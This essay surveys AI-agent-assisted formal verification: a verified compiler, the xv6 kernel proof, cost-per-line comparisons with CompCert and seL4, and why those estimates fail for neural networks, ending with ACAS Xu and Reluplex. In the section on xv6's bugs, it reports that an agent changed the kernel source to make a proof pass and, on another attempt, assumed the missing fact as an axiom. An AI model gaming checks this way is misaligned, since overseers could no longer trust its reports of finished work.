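Tests of the optimizations led to 14 more repairs. In several cases the checker had rejected a valid optimization, but one rejection exposed a real mistake in register allocation. The allocator had put the result of a useless assignment in the same register as a value the program still needed, which would have overwritten that value. Because the checker rejected the allocation, the compiler did not output the incorrect code.

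Agents made all the repairs, including updates to the proofs. The five repairs to the printer and the processor model cost $19.19 at list prices, and further random tests found no more errors. Rinard also looked for signs that the agent had written code mainly to pass the original benchmarks. He found none, since a few repairs were enough to make Axon work on new random programs. This is reasonable evidence that the code is not limited to the benchmarks, though an agent wrote both the tests and the compiler.

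### How far this revises CompCert's person-years

Leroy's 2009 compiler took about 660 person-days to develop and is 42,000 lines long. Axon is nearly as long, and Rinard can't have spent more than 34 days supervising it. Taken at face value, these figures imply a 19-fold reduction in human working time.

Part of that saving has nothing to do with AI. The seL4 team's proof took 11 person-years, and the team thought it could do it again in 6 because it now knew how. If the same held for CompCert, the factor would fall to about 10. Rinard also had published work to build on, and he thinks earlier verified compilers are almost certainly in the agent's training data.

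The projects also differ in what they had to prove. Much of CompCert deals with function calls, the stack and pointers into memory, which Axon's language mostly avoids. The CertiCoq experiment used a more realistic compiler, but it covered only one pass and had a finished proof of a similar pass as a template. Most of CompCert's 14 passes would have no such template, so multiplying the experiment's four days by 14 to get 56 days would not give a reliable estimate for the whole compiler.

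None of these projects produced a verified C compiler, so they don't provide a new figure to replace three or six person-years. They do show that writing out a proof whose main idea is known can now take days of light supervision instead of months of expert work. With agents, repeating CompCert might well take months of expert time rather than years, but this is a guess.

Agents reduce the work of reading the definitions much less. CompCert's definitions were about 4,200 lines long in 2009. Axon's definitions of its source language and the processor are about 700 lines long, and the agent wrote all of them. Rinard scanned them and thought them broadly plausible, but did not audit them closely. The mistake about negative numbers was in these definitions.

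## The xv6 kernel, verified in 102 days with AI agents

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how they verified a whole kernel, xv6, in 102 days with Claude Code. A kernel is a harder test for AI agents than a compiler because it shares the machine with devices and with programs that may be hostile, while a compiler works on one program at a time without interference.

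xv6 is a small version of Unix for teaching. MIT's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system* dates it to the summer of 2006. The current version runs on RISC-V, an open processor design. It can run many programs at once on eight processor cores, and it has a file system that should survive a power cut. Its developers wrote it for students to read and modify, without planning to prove anything about it.

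### What the console may show

The main theorem is about what a person at the keyboard could see. A trace records every character typed or printed on the console, and every time the power goes on or off. In outline, the theorem is:

```
for every run of the hardware model that starts with
the xv6 kernel and its original disk:

    the typed input has a permitted form
        ⟹   the console output is one of the legal outputs
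```

Suppose the user types `echo hello world`, a command that prints the words after it. The legal output is a start-up message, the `$` prompt and then `hello world`, or one of a few error messages if, say, memory runs out. In another example from Kaashoek and Zeldovich, the user types `echo again > f`, which stores the word "again" in a file called f, and then turns the machine off and on. The command `cat f | grep a`, which prints the lines of f that contain an "a", must then print `again`.

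The permitted forms cover a handful of commands and some ways of combining them. If the user types `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem no longer covers what the console shows, even after a restart, but it still guarantees that the kernel's invariants hold. The `seccomp` command runs an unverified program in a sandbox, where it can't open or delete files. The console may then show anything until the next restart, because the sandboxed program could print a fake prompt.

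This short theorem rules out many errors. To print `hello world`, the kernel has to load three programs from disk, give each its own memory, and perhaps move them between cores while interrupts arrive. Any mistake in these steps that could put a wrong character on the console would make the theorem false.

But the theorem only limits what the machine may print. A machine that never printed anything would satisfy it, much as a compiler that rejects every program would satisfy Leroy's theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it prints, but that doesn't prove the kernel will never hang. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program learning another's data.

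### A theorem about the compiled file

The proof is about the compiled and linked binary, which contains 8,725 processor instructions. The compiler is therefore outside the trusted base, but the proof has to justify whatever the compiler did. At one point xv6 divides a number by 360. Because the number is always an exact multiple of 360, GCC replaced the slow division with a shift and a multiplication by a 19-digit constant. The agents had to prove that this gives the same answer.

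RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, publishes a formal description of a RISC-V core in a language called Sail. The description breaks each instruction into smaller steps, such as fetching the instruction and translating its memory addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added their own models of shared memory, the disk, the serial ports and the power supply. In the combined model, eight cores and all the devices take steps in any order, and the power can fail between any two steps.

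On real hardware, a core can briefly read an old value after another core has written a new one. To account for this, the memory model keeps a log of all writes and gives each core a position in that log. When a core reads an address, it gets either the latest value as of its position or any value written later in the log. If the log contains "x = 0" and then "x = 1", a core whose position lies between the two may read either value.

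### Reasoning about one core at a time

Two cores that take ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, so nobody can prove a kernel correct by checking every possible order. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used concurrent separation logic, in which every piece of memory has an owner, and a proof about some code may use only the memory that code owns. Ownership exists only in the proof, not in the running kernel.

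Their example is a function that adds one to a shared counter. The processor loads the counter, adds one and stores the result. If two cores both load 5, both store 6, and one of the additions is lost. The kernel prevents this with a lock, a number in memory that is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when some core has taken it. The proof attaches an invariant to the lock:

```
either   lock = 0   and the lock owns the counter
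or       lock = 1   and the core that took the lock owns the counter
```

A core takes the lock with an instruction that writes 1 and returns the old value in one indivisible step. If the old value was 1, another core holds the lock, so this one tries again. If it was 0, ownership of the counter passes to this core. The proof can then treat the load, the addition and the store as if no other core existed, since no other code may touch the counter. When the core releases the lock by writing 0, ownership returns to the lock. This argument covers every interleaving, as long as the proofs of all other code follow the same rules.

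A kernel also never finishes, so there is no final result to verify. The claim is instead that the machine can safely keep running forever. The proof of each function shows that the function is safe to run if its caller's proof shows that it is safe to continue afterwards. These proofs link back to the first instruction that runs after the machine is turned on.

The last step, called the adequacy theorem, turns all this into a statement about the hardware model that doesn't mention ownership. It requires a proof that every invariant holds at the start, which rules out any invariant that no machine could satisfy.

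### Lines, prompts and dollars

The development has 1,597,440 lines of Rocq. Conventional tools generated 331,166 of them, mostly from the compiled programs and the Sail description, and agents wrote the other 1,266,274. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, so the agents wrote about 190 lines of Rocq for each line of kernel code, whereas the ratio for seL4 was 23.

That difference is partly stylistic. The agents wrote long proofs that spell out each step, because Rocq checks these faster than short ones that search for an answer. The whole development shrank by about half when Kaashoek and Zeldovich later had an agent move it to Lean.

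They took the following figures from Claude Code's records, except the last, which is the amount they say they paid. About 9% of the sessions are missing because the program deletes old records by default, so the true totals are somewhat higher.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Prompts typed by the two researchers | 6,058, with a median length of 13 words |
| Agent sessions | 492, which started another 2,765 runs of sub-agents |
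| Agent running time, added up over sessions | 2,153 hours |
| Time during which at least one session was running | 1,272 hours |
| Text the models produced | 235.3 million tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Text the models read | 174.3 billion tokens, 171.8 billion of them from a cache |
| Claude subscriptions | Under $3,000 |

A typical prompt was "finish the consoleintr proof". In most of the long prompts, a researcher told an agent what abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. On average, the two researchers typed one prompt for every 21 minutes of agent time, compared with one every eight or nine minutes in the work on CertiGC.

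The $3,000 excludes several rented machines and the researchers' own pay. It also depends on flat-rate subscriptions, whose price may not reflect the cost of the computing. At a hypothetical price of ten cents per million cached tokens, those tokens alone would have cost about $17,000. Both figures are much smaller than the $6 million Heiser gives for the seL4 proof.

Routine maintenance also took little effort. Any change to xv6's source moves instructions around in the compiled file and breaks proofs throughout the development. This happened 26 times, and the median repair took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the change added a check to the kernel, which also altered a specification. Most of the 26 updates didn't change the kernel's design, so they aren't comparable with seL4's reply capabilities, which forced the seL4 team to rework its invariants.

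### Person-days per line

Assuming days of ordinary length, the project took at most 204 person-days, with both researchers working on all 102 days. That is 0.03 person-days per line of kernel. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* cites 20 person-years for seL4, which is 4,400 person-days at 220 working days a year, or about 0.5 person-days per line.

| seL4 effort used for the comparison | Person-days per line | Multiple of xv6's figure |
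|---|---|---|
| 20 person-years, including tools and frameworks | 0.51 | 16.5 |
| 11 person-years, for the proof alone | 0.28 | 9 |
| 6 person-years, the team's forecast for a similar new kernel | 0.15 | 5 |

The first row is the obvious comparison because Kaashoek and Zeldovich also built a framework during their 102 days, although they started with much more than the seL4 team had. The Sail description of the processor already existed, as did Iris, the Rocq library on which they based their logic. For the file system, they followed the approach of Perennial, an earlier framework they had helped develop for proving that storage survives crashes. The third row allows for inherited tools, but it relies on an untested forecast.

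They were also unusually well qualified. MIT's source code page, *xv6 riscv*, lists Kaashoek as one of two people who receive error reports. He and Zeldovich had been publishing on verified file systems since 2015. The seL4 team knew its own kernel just as well, so their expertise matters less for the comparison than for anyone who hopes to repeat the result with a kernel they didn't write.

The seL4 and xv6 proofs each establish things the other doesn't. The seL4 proof covers a kernel that runs on one core, mostly with interrupts off, and it leaves out devices that write to memory by themselves. The xv6 proof covers multiple cores, a kernel that can be interrupted, and such devices, plus a file system and several user programs. But the seL4 team proved that every kernel call finishes, and later that programs can't read each other's data (with some exceptions). Kaashoek and Zeldovich have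 proved neither for xv6.

The seL4 team also had to write proofs that people could understand and repair, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to read theirs. They think proving a kernel correct by hand at the level of single instructions would have been prohibitively tedious, which seems right.

No human project is directly comparable to this one, so the figures support only a rough estimate that the verification would have taken at least several times as much expert labour without AI agents.

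### What stayed slow

The agents were good at proving that a function met a clear specification, but poor at inventing the abstractions needed to write one. In the file system, for example, they described every operation in terms of raw disk blocks, and the statements became so long and fragile that the work stalled. The agents could finish the proofs once Kaashoek and Zeldovich had made them define files, directories and a file tree.

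When a goal was vague, an agent could spend days adding lemmas and special cases without getting closer to a finished proof. This happened with the proof that arbitrary user programs can run safely, with the kernel's address translation, and with crashes in the file system, each of which took three attempts. The researchers say that in every case they hadn't fully understood the problem. They learned from watching the agent fail, threw its work away, and started a new agent with a more precise goal.

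Other agents sometimes broke a spiral. One agent spent about two days redesigning the proof of the disk cache for the more realistic memory model. Two more agents then reviewed its design, and the three exchanged about ten drafts in a few hours. The first agent finished the proof in another two hours.

Finding the right specification by trial and error was slow even when nothing went wrong. To prove the theorem about `echo hello world`, an agent would try the proof and find that the specification of some kernel call was too weak. It then had to strengthen that specification and repair everything that depended on it before trying again. Each round took on the order of an hour and usually exposed one problem.

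The most serious failure was in a theorem that Rocq had accepted. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to file away the notes on finished work, expecting that to be all of them. The agent replied that crash safety was unfinished. The theorem assumed that after every power cut the machine restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover a disk that a crash had left half-written. An agent had recorded this in the project's notes, in a long list of minor details that neither researcher had read in full.

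### Three of the thirteen bugs

The project uncovered ten bugs in the kernel, one in the `grep` program and two in the Sail tools and processor description.

One kernel bug concerned inodes, the numbered records on disk that describe files. When the last program using a deleted file stopped using it, the kernel marked the inode as free but briefly still counted that program as a user. In that moment, a second program could create a new file with the same inode and delete it. Because the first program was still counted, the kernel would leave the inode for that program to free. But the first program had already finished its freeing step, so the inode would stay unavailable until the next restart.

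An agent ran into this bug while trying to prove the inode allocation function correct, but didn't recognize it. On one attempt it changed the kernel's source code so that the proof would succeed. On another it assumed the missing fact as an axiom. The researchers caught the source change because the agent had no permission to alter the official copy of xv6, and they caught the axiom because an automatic report lists every axiom the main theorem depends on.

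Another bug appeared only when the agents combined two finished proofs. Programs and the kernel had separate routines for printing to the console, and each routine was correct on its own. But both proofs assumed ownership of the same output buffer, so the adequacy theorem could not hold. On a real machine, both routines could check that the buffer had room and then overfill it. This is good evidence that the top-level theorem catches mistakes in the specifications underneath it.

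The third bug was in the Sail model of the hardware. A processor uses a page table to translate a program's addresses into physical ones, and it marks an entry when the program uses that page. The modeled processor wrote the marked entry back without checking that it was still valid. If one core had just deleted the entry, another core could restore it, along with access to memory that the kernel had taken away. The model's maintainers agreed this was an error. Adopting the corrected version took 10.9 hours of agent time.

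### What people still have to read

People don't need to read most of the 1.6 million lines, including 85,030 lines of specifications for the kernel's functions. If one of these specifications is wrong in a way that matters, the main theorem won't follow from it. People do need to read the main theorem and every definition it depends on.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Rocq to count those definitions for three versions of the theorem. The version about console output depends on 4,627 lines, the version about only file-system consistency on 4,035, and the general version from which they derive the other two on 6,660. Each also depends on about 21,000 lines of the Sail description. The 4,627 lines for the console version include roughly 1,200 on memory and the machine as a whole, 1,800 on devices, and 1,600 on which console sessions are legal.

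Few readers will check a 21,000-line processor description, but other people use it too, which offers some reassurance. The models that Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote themselves have not had such outside use. The two researchers compared the complete hardware model with an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, using 77 small test programs, and found 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless. But the disk model carried out requests strictly in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them, so the agents had to revise the disk driver's invariant and proofs.

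Tests like these reveal only the differences they trigger, and some known differences remain. For instance, the Sail model gives every core a cache of exactly 64 address translations, arranged in one particular way. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover a processor whose cache is arranged differently.

The 1,600 lines about console sessions also need a careful reader, even though the commands are simple. The original `grep` stopped searching without warning when it reached a line of 1,023 characters or more. The corrected version continues to the next line, but it never reports a match in a line that long. Someone who knew only that `grep` had been verified would probably not expect it to miss those matches.

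## Whether cost per line of code carries over to a neural network

All the costs so far are for programs that people or AI agents wrote line by line. It is tempting to extend them to AI models with an argument like this:

1. The effort of a proof rises with the size of the thing one verifies.
2. A leading AI model is vastly larger than any program with a correctness proof.
3. Therefore, verifying such a model would take impossibly long.

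Hatfield-Dodds (2024) calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about" in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on AI safety. He thinks that even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully.

His claim is about tools. To turn it into a figure for labour, one needs a rate, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, supplies the usual one, seL4's half a person-day per line. (He is writing about ordinary software and does not apply the rate to weights.) A trillion weights is a realistic size for a model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at that scale. The calculation is then:

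```
1 trillion weights × 0.5 person-days   =  500 billion person-days
500 billion ÷ 220 working days a year  ≈  2.3 billion person-years
```

At the rate of the xv6 project, 0.03 person-days per line, the estimate drops to about 140 million person-years. If effort grows with the square of size, starting from the 11 person-years of the seL4 proof, it rises to about 145 quadrillion person-years. These estimates differ by a factor of a billion, but their main problem is that they all depend on counting each weight as a line of code.

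### Why a weight is not a line of code

A line of code has a job. If a line in seL4's scheduler should make one list entry point back to another and doesn't, it is wrong, and the proof will get stuck there. A typical layer of a neural network computes each of its outputs like this, where the x's are the layer's inputs and the W's and b are weights:

```
output  =  b + W1·x1 + W2·x2 + ... + Wn·xn
```

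Suppose the weight W2 is 0.0173. Nobody intended that value, so it is neither correct nor incorrect by itself. Training from a different random start would probably have given W2 a different value and produced a network that works about as well. The cost per line for seL4 is an average over lines that each had to do something in particular, but an individual weight has no such task to put a cost on.

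The number of weights can also change without changing what there is to prove. Replacing each unit in a network's inner layers with two copies, each passing on half of the original's output, at least doubles the number of weights. Apart from rounding, the new network computes the same function, so any proof about the old network's outputs needs only one short extra argument to cover the new one. A cost estimate proportional to the number of weights would still at least double.

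CompCert's developers could prove its 14 passes one at a time because they had defined exactly what each pass hands to the next. Nobody has specified what each layer of a neural network should hand to the next. Training adjusts all the layers together to improve the final score, and the values passed between them can represent whatever improves that score. One can shuffle the units of a layer, shuffle the next layer's weights to match, and get the same outputs. Researchers may be able to find structure in a trained network afterwards, but it need not be tidy.

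The lowest estimates for verifying a million-line program depended on splitting it into independent parts. Training gives no reason to expect that a network has such parts, so in this respect a network is harder to verify than a program.

### The short program and its trillion inputs

To the program that runs a model, the weights are data. CompCert's theorem covers source programs of any length, and nobody estimates its cost by adding up the lines of all the programs people will compile with it. A theorem about the code that runs a network can have the same form:

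```
for all weights W and all inputs x:
    run(W, x)  =  the function that W defines, applied to x
```

Proving this takes the same work for ten weights as for a trillion.

The program itself can be short because a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, repeats a few operations many times. The most distinctive one is attention, which lets the model combine information from different positions in a text. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, define it in one line:

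```
attention(Q, K, V, M)  =  softmax( Q·Kᵀ / √d  +  M ) · V
```

Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the text, and d is the width of Q and K. The product Q·Kᵀ scores how relevant each position is to every other. The mask M blocks some positions, usually later ones. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the result is a weighted average of the rows of V.

Suppose a plain version of the whole program takes 1,000 lines. At half a person-day per line, proving it correct would take about 2.3 person-years, a billionth of the naive figure. Companies instead use specialized routines for graphics processors (GPUs), compilers that rearrange the arithmetic, and code that divides the work among many machines. That software may be large enough for the estimates for a million-line program to apply. It is still conventional software, so the record of verification effort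 is relevant to it.

### Who writes a proof about the weights

To verify the trained network itself, people write an algorithm that bounds the network's output, or a verified checker for the results of such an algorithm. A computer then does the weight-by-weight part of the proof.

George and colleagues give a small example, a classifier that recognizes handwritten digits from 64 numbers describing an image. It has one output for each of the ten digits, so it has 640 weights, not counting its constants. At half a person-day per weight, verifying it would take 320 person-days. A checker written in Lean confirmed for 318 of 360 test images that changing each of the 64 numbers by up to 0.02 could not change the classifier's answer, averaging 0.032 milliseconds per image.

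A network with one layer is about the easiest case, and the checker took human work to write, but that work doesn't grow with the number of weights. For larger networks the constraint is computing time, which can be severe. In another experiment, George and colleagues ran one step of a search for a stable control system, first in ordinary Python and then in Lean with an exact definition of computer arithmetic. For a network 100 units wide, Python took about 0.015 seconds and Lean about 1,212 seconds, some 80,000 times as long.

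The other constraint is the specification. A property like honesty still has no formula to prove, and hiring more people to write proofs would not produce one.

### Proved code around the network

Researchers have been proving things about machine-learning code since at least 2017, when Selsam, Liang and Dill presented Certigrad in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*. Certigrad is a system for training networks, written and proved correct in Lean. They built it because bugs in training code are unusually hard to notice. Noisy data or a poor choice of model can also make a network learn badly, and people tend to blame those before they suspect a programming error.

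Training relies on the gradient, which states how much the cost (a measure of how bad the outputs are) would change if each weight changed slightly. Some networks make random choices as they run, so a single run can only give an estimate of the gradient. The main theorem about Certigrad is that these estimates are right on average, for every network g one can build in the system and every setting θ of its weights:

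```
average of bprop(g, θ, X) over the random choices X
    =  gradient, with respect to θ, of the average cost of g
```

The network has to meet some conditions, for example that the necessary derivatives exist.

Selsam and colleagues give a toy example of how a proof catches a mistake. The derivative of log(1 + eˣ) is eˣ/(1 + eˣ), but suppose a programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ). The attempt to prove the code correct then ends with the goal 1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false, and its right-hand side is the correct derivative. While proving Certigrad itself correct, Selsam and colleagues found two errors in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results.

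The proof is about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but a computer rounds them. Selsam and colleagues accept that this "technically invalidates the specification". They also relied on an unverified library for multiplying matrices. With that library, Certigrad trained a small image model only 7% more slowly than TensorFlow, Google's standard system at the time.

TorchLean, the 2026 framework that includes the digit classifier, has a similar theorem for networks without random choices. George and colleagues prove that their procedure for backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients, gives the exact derivative for any network of supported operations, provided that the derivative rule for each operation is right. Backpropagation works backwards from the output and, if a network uses a value in two places, must add the contributions from both. In x·x, for example, each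 use of x contributes x, so the derivative is 2x. A program that overwrote the first contribution with the second would return x.

This theorem is also about real numbers. TorchLean includes a precise model of 32-bit computer arithmetic, but the proofs do not cover the fast GPU routines. Users have to assume that those routines match the definitions, though they can test this.

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) partly close that gap in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*. They had AI agents write GPU routines for 30 standard tasks, such as multiplying matrices, and prove in Lean that each routine gives the same result as the TorchLean definition, bit for bit, on every permitted input. Claude Opus 5 did this for all 30 in about nine hours. A separate tool, VerCors, checked that the many threads of a routine don't interfere with one another or use memory they shouldn't. For 22 of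 the 30 tasks, the agent produced a single version that passed both checks.

The proofs were strict enough to catch small discrepancies. One agent used a faster, approximate version of the exponential function and had to put the standard one back. In another case, a routine returned negative zero where the definition gives positive zero, a difference that random tests would probably miss.

Hatfield-Dodds argued that if one treats computer arithmetic as real arithmetic, the conclusions "will be completely irrelevant". That seems too strong, since Certigrad's proof over real numbers rules out mistakes like the wrong derivative. Browne and colleagues also show that this simplification is no longer necessary, at least for small routines. Their proofs still rely on an unproved translator from GPU code to Lean and on an automatic solver, and they treat functions such as the exponential as unknowns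 that behave identically on both sides. Browne and colleagues warn against trusting a certificate too much, because it holds only under its stated assumptions.

Other projects verify other layers of the software. According to *AccelSync* (2026), TensorRight verifies the rules that compilers such as XLA and TVM use to rewrite a network's operations, which makes it perhaps the closest analogue to a CompCert pass. TrainVerify is for models too large for one machine. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), it checks that a plan for dividing the training among many processors is mathematically equivalent to the undivided model.

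None of these results can show that a model is safe, because a theorem that holds for all weights applies equally to a helpful assistant and to a model trained to write malware. Proving that the gradients are correct has the same limitation, since a verified training program will accurately optimize for flattery if the loss function rewards it. The proofs can rule out some silent faults, such as an incorrect mask that exposes the words a model is supposed to predict.

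### Seven weeks at the top

AI models change much faster than the C language and the processors that CompCert's proof covers. Epoch AI's 2026 data insight on GPT-4's lead ranks models by an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

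If a new model took the lead every seven weeks, about 37 models would take and lose it in the five years that CompCert's first proof took. Even the xv6 proof took 102 days, longer than any of those 17 leads lasted.

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. Epoch AI counts any increase in the index as a change of leader, including some increases within the margin of error. People also continue to use a model after a better one appears. An operator who valued a proof enough could keep the same weights for years, much as MTU's programmers stayed with the 1999 version of C, though its model would fall further behind newer ones. It is more useful to compare the life of a model with the time needed to update an existing proof for its successor. That time depends on what the proof is about.

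| What someone has proved | New weights, same design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation computes the gradient | Still holds | Holds if every operation has a proved rule |
| A GPU routine matches its definition | Still holds | New or changed routines need new proofs |
| A plan for dividing the training is equivalent to the undivided model | Still holds | Needs a new check |
| A checker accepts only valid bounds on a network's outputs | Still holds | May need additions for new operations |
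| One particular network keeps its answer under small changes to certain inputs | Needs a new check | Needs a new check |

Only the last row concerns what a trained network does, and only there does retraining undo the result.

A proof of that kind can survive a very small change in the weights if it left some margin. Suppose an output is the sum of 1,000 weights, each multiplied by an input between −1 and 1, and someone has proved that it never exceeds 4.2 when the limit is 5. If further training moves each weight by at most 0.0008, the output moves by at most 1,000 × 0.0008 = 0.8, so it stays within the limit. But in a network with many layers, a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones and can grow as it does, so the tolerance is usually far smaller. When a developer trains a new model from scratch, its weights don't correspond to the old ones at all.

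Retraining a neural network can change every weight at once. This may not matter much where the check is automatic, because one can rerun it. It matters far more if people had to study the old network to find the intermediate statements on which the proof relies. Even in ordinary code, a small change can require a lot of proof work, as seL4's reply capabilities did.

### The inference without the person-years

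The argument from CompCert can be repaired, but the cost per line has to go. The best version of it seems to be this:

1. A proof about a model's behaviour needs an exact statement of that behaviour, and for the properties people most want, such as honesty, nobody has one.
2. Where an exact statement exists, its truth depends on many weights acting together, and training provides no interfaces at which to divide the proof.
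3. Without such divisions, the proof needs either a computation over the whole network, which existing tools can't usefully do at the size of leading models, or structure that researchers find by studying the weights.
4. Developers replace leading models quickly, and whatever in the proof depended on the old weights has to be checked or found again.
5. Therefore, nobody currently knows how to prove such properties of a leading model, however much labour is available.

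In one way this conclusion is more discouraging than an estimate of 2.3 billion person-years. AI agents have already reduced the labour of writing proofs and may reduce it much further, but that alone would not supply the missing specification or interfaces. The conclusion is based on what people know now, and it would no longer follow if someone found a way to state the property, or to train networks that divide into parts with exact descriptions. Training such networks would be similar to what CompCert's developers did when they wrote a new compiler to suit the proof.

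Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes avoiding the problem by having a network write ordinary code with a proof, then deploying that code instead of the network. In his 2025 results, models produced such code for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language with an automatic prover, and for 27% in Lean. The cost per line would then apply again, at the lower rates that agents have made possible.

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of verified tools but doubts they can replace learned systems, because he doesn't expect explicit software to beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People never managed to write down the rules for many of those tasks, such as holding a conversation, so the network has no full specification to prove its code against.

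## Proving properties of trained networks, from ACAS Xu to today

Some trained networks have jobs so narrow that people can specify part of them exactly. The best-known examples come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of these networks with a program of the same name. Researchers still use the networks as a benchmark, so there is a nine-year record of progress on them.

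### Forty-five small networks

The advice originally came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. Engineers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

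Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons in six layers, and about 13,000 weights. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and applies the ReLU function, which leaves a positive sum unchanged (the neuron is "active") and turns a negative one into 0 (the neuron is "inactive").

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The table shows seven of them.

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
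| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | |
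| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

When a property is false, Reluplex supplies an input that violates it. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the researchers expected to fix it by retraining.

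They also tested **local robustness**, which became the most common property in the field. A network is locally robust at an input x if small changes to x can't change its answer:

```
for every x' in which each number differs from x by at most δ:
    answer(x') = answer(x)
```

At one input, proving this took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1 on the same network, because the larger range of inputs left more possibilities to check.

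### Why the worst case is hard

If we know which neurons are active, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs 0, so the whole network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. Standard methods can quickly find the extreme values of such a function. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive, a number with 91 digits.

Reluplex avoids most of them. It looks for an input that violates the property and guesses the state of a neuron only when it can't make progress otherwise. Each guess narrows the possible values of other neurons, and guessing the states of about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the rest. The first property in the table still took 1.5 million guesses.

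Katz and colleagues also argued that no method can always avoid the explosion, by showing that the problem is NP-complete. This puts it among a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, and a fast method for any one of them would solve all the others. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true (1) or false (0) and a list of conditions such as "p or q or r", and the question is whether all the conditions can hold at once. A single ReLU can test one condition:

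```
condition  =  1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r))
```

If p, q and r are all 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one of them is 1, the number inside the ReLU is 0 or less, so the result is 1. The network adds the results for all n conditions, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that quickly found the maximum output of any network would therefore also quickly solve any such puzzle.

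In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in this proof. For example, the proof involves guessing an input and checking it, but the original set no limit on how many digits that input might need. They showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. They also showed that if the number of ReLU neurons is capped, the problem can be solved in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network. The explosion in solving time therefore comes from the undecided neurons rather than from extra weights alone.

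The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out proofs about particular networks. It does imply that true properties can be harder to certify than false ones are to refute. A single bad input refutes a property, and anyone can check it by running the network. But a proof that no bad input exists can be very long, and under a standard conjecture, no proof format can keep all such proofs short.

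### Intervals, lines and a split

Today's leading tools start by calculating limits on the output and divide the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how this works:

```
inputs:    x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1
neuron 1:  a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
neuron 2:  a2 = ReLU(x1)
output:    y  = a1 − a2
```

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.2.

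The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The sum x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so a1 lies between 0 and 2, while a2 lies between 0 and 1. The upper bound on y is therefore 2 − 0 = 2, which is too high to prove the property. This bound combines a1 = 2, which requires x1 = 1, with a2 = 0, which requires x1 to be 0 or negative. No input meets both conditions, but the method can't rule out the combination because it doesn't track that both neurons depend on x1.

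Linear bounds keep that information. Instead of a number, they give each neuron an upper and a lower limit that are simple formulas in the inputs. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 2)/2, which gives an upper limit on a1. For a2 one needs a lower limit, because the output subtracts it. Any line α·x1 with α between 0 and 1 stays at or below ReLU(x1). With α = ½:

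```
y  ≤  (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 − x1/2  =  1 + x2/2  ≤  1.5
```

Now x1 cancels out, and the limit falls from 2 to 1.5. Setting α to 0 or 1 would give 2 again. Modern tools adjust these slopes automatically, much as training adjusts weights.

The limit of 1.5 is still above 1.2, so the last step is to split on neuron 1, whose sign is undecided, and treat its two states separately:

```
if x1 + x2 ≥ 0:   y = x1 + x2 − a2  ≤  x1 + x2 − x1  =  x2  ≤  1
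if x1 + x2 < 0:   y = 0 − a2  ≤  0
```

The first line uses the fact that ReLU(x1) is never less than x1. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property. Neuron 2 was also undecided, but the proof works without splitting it.

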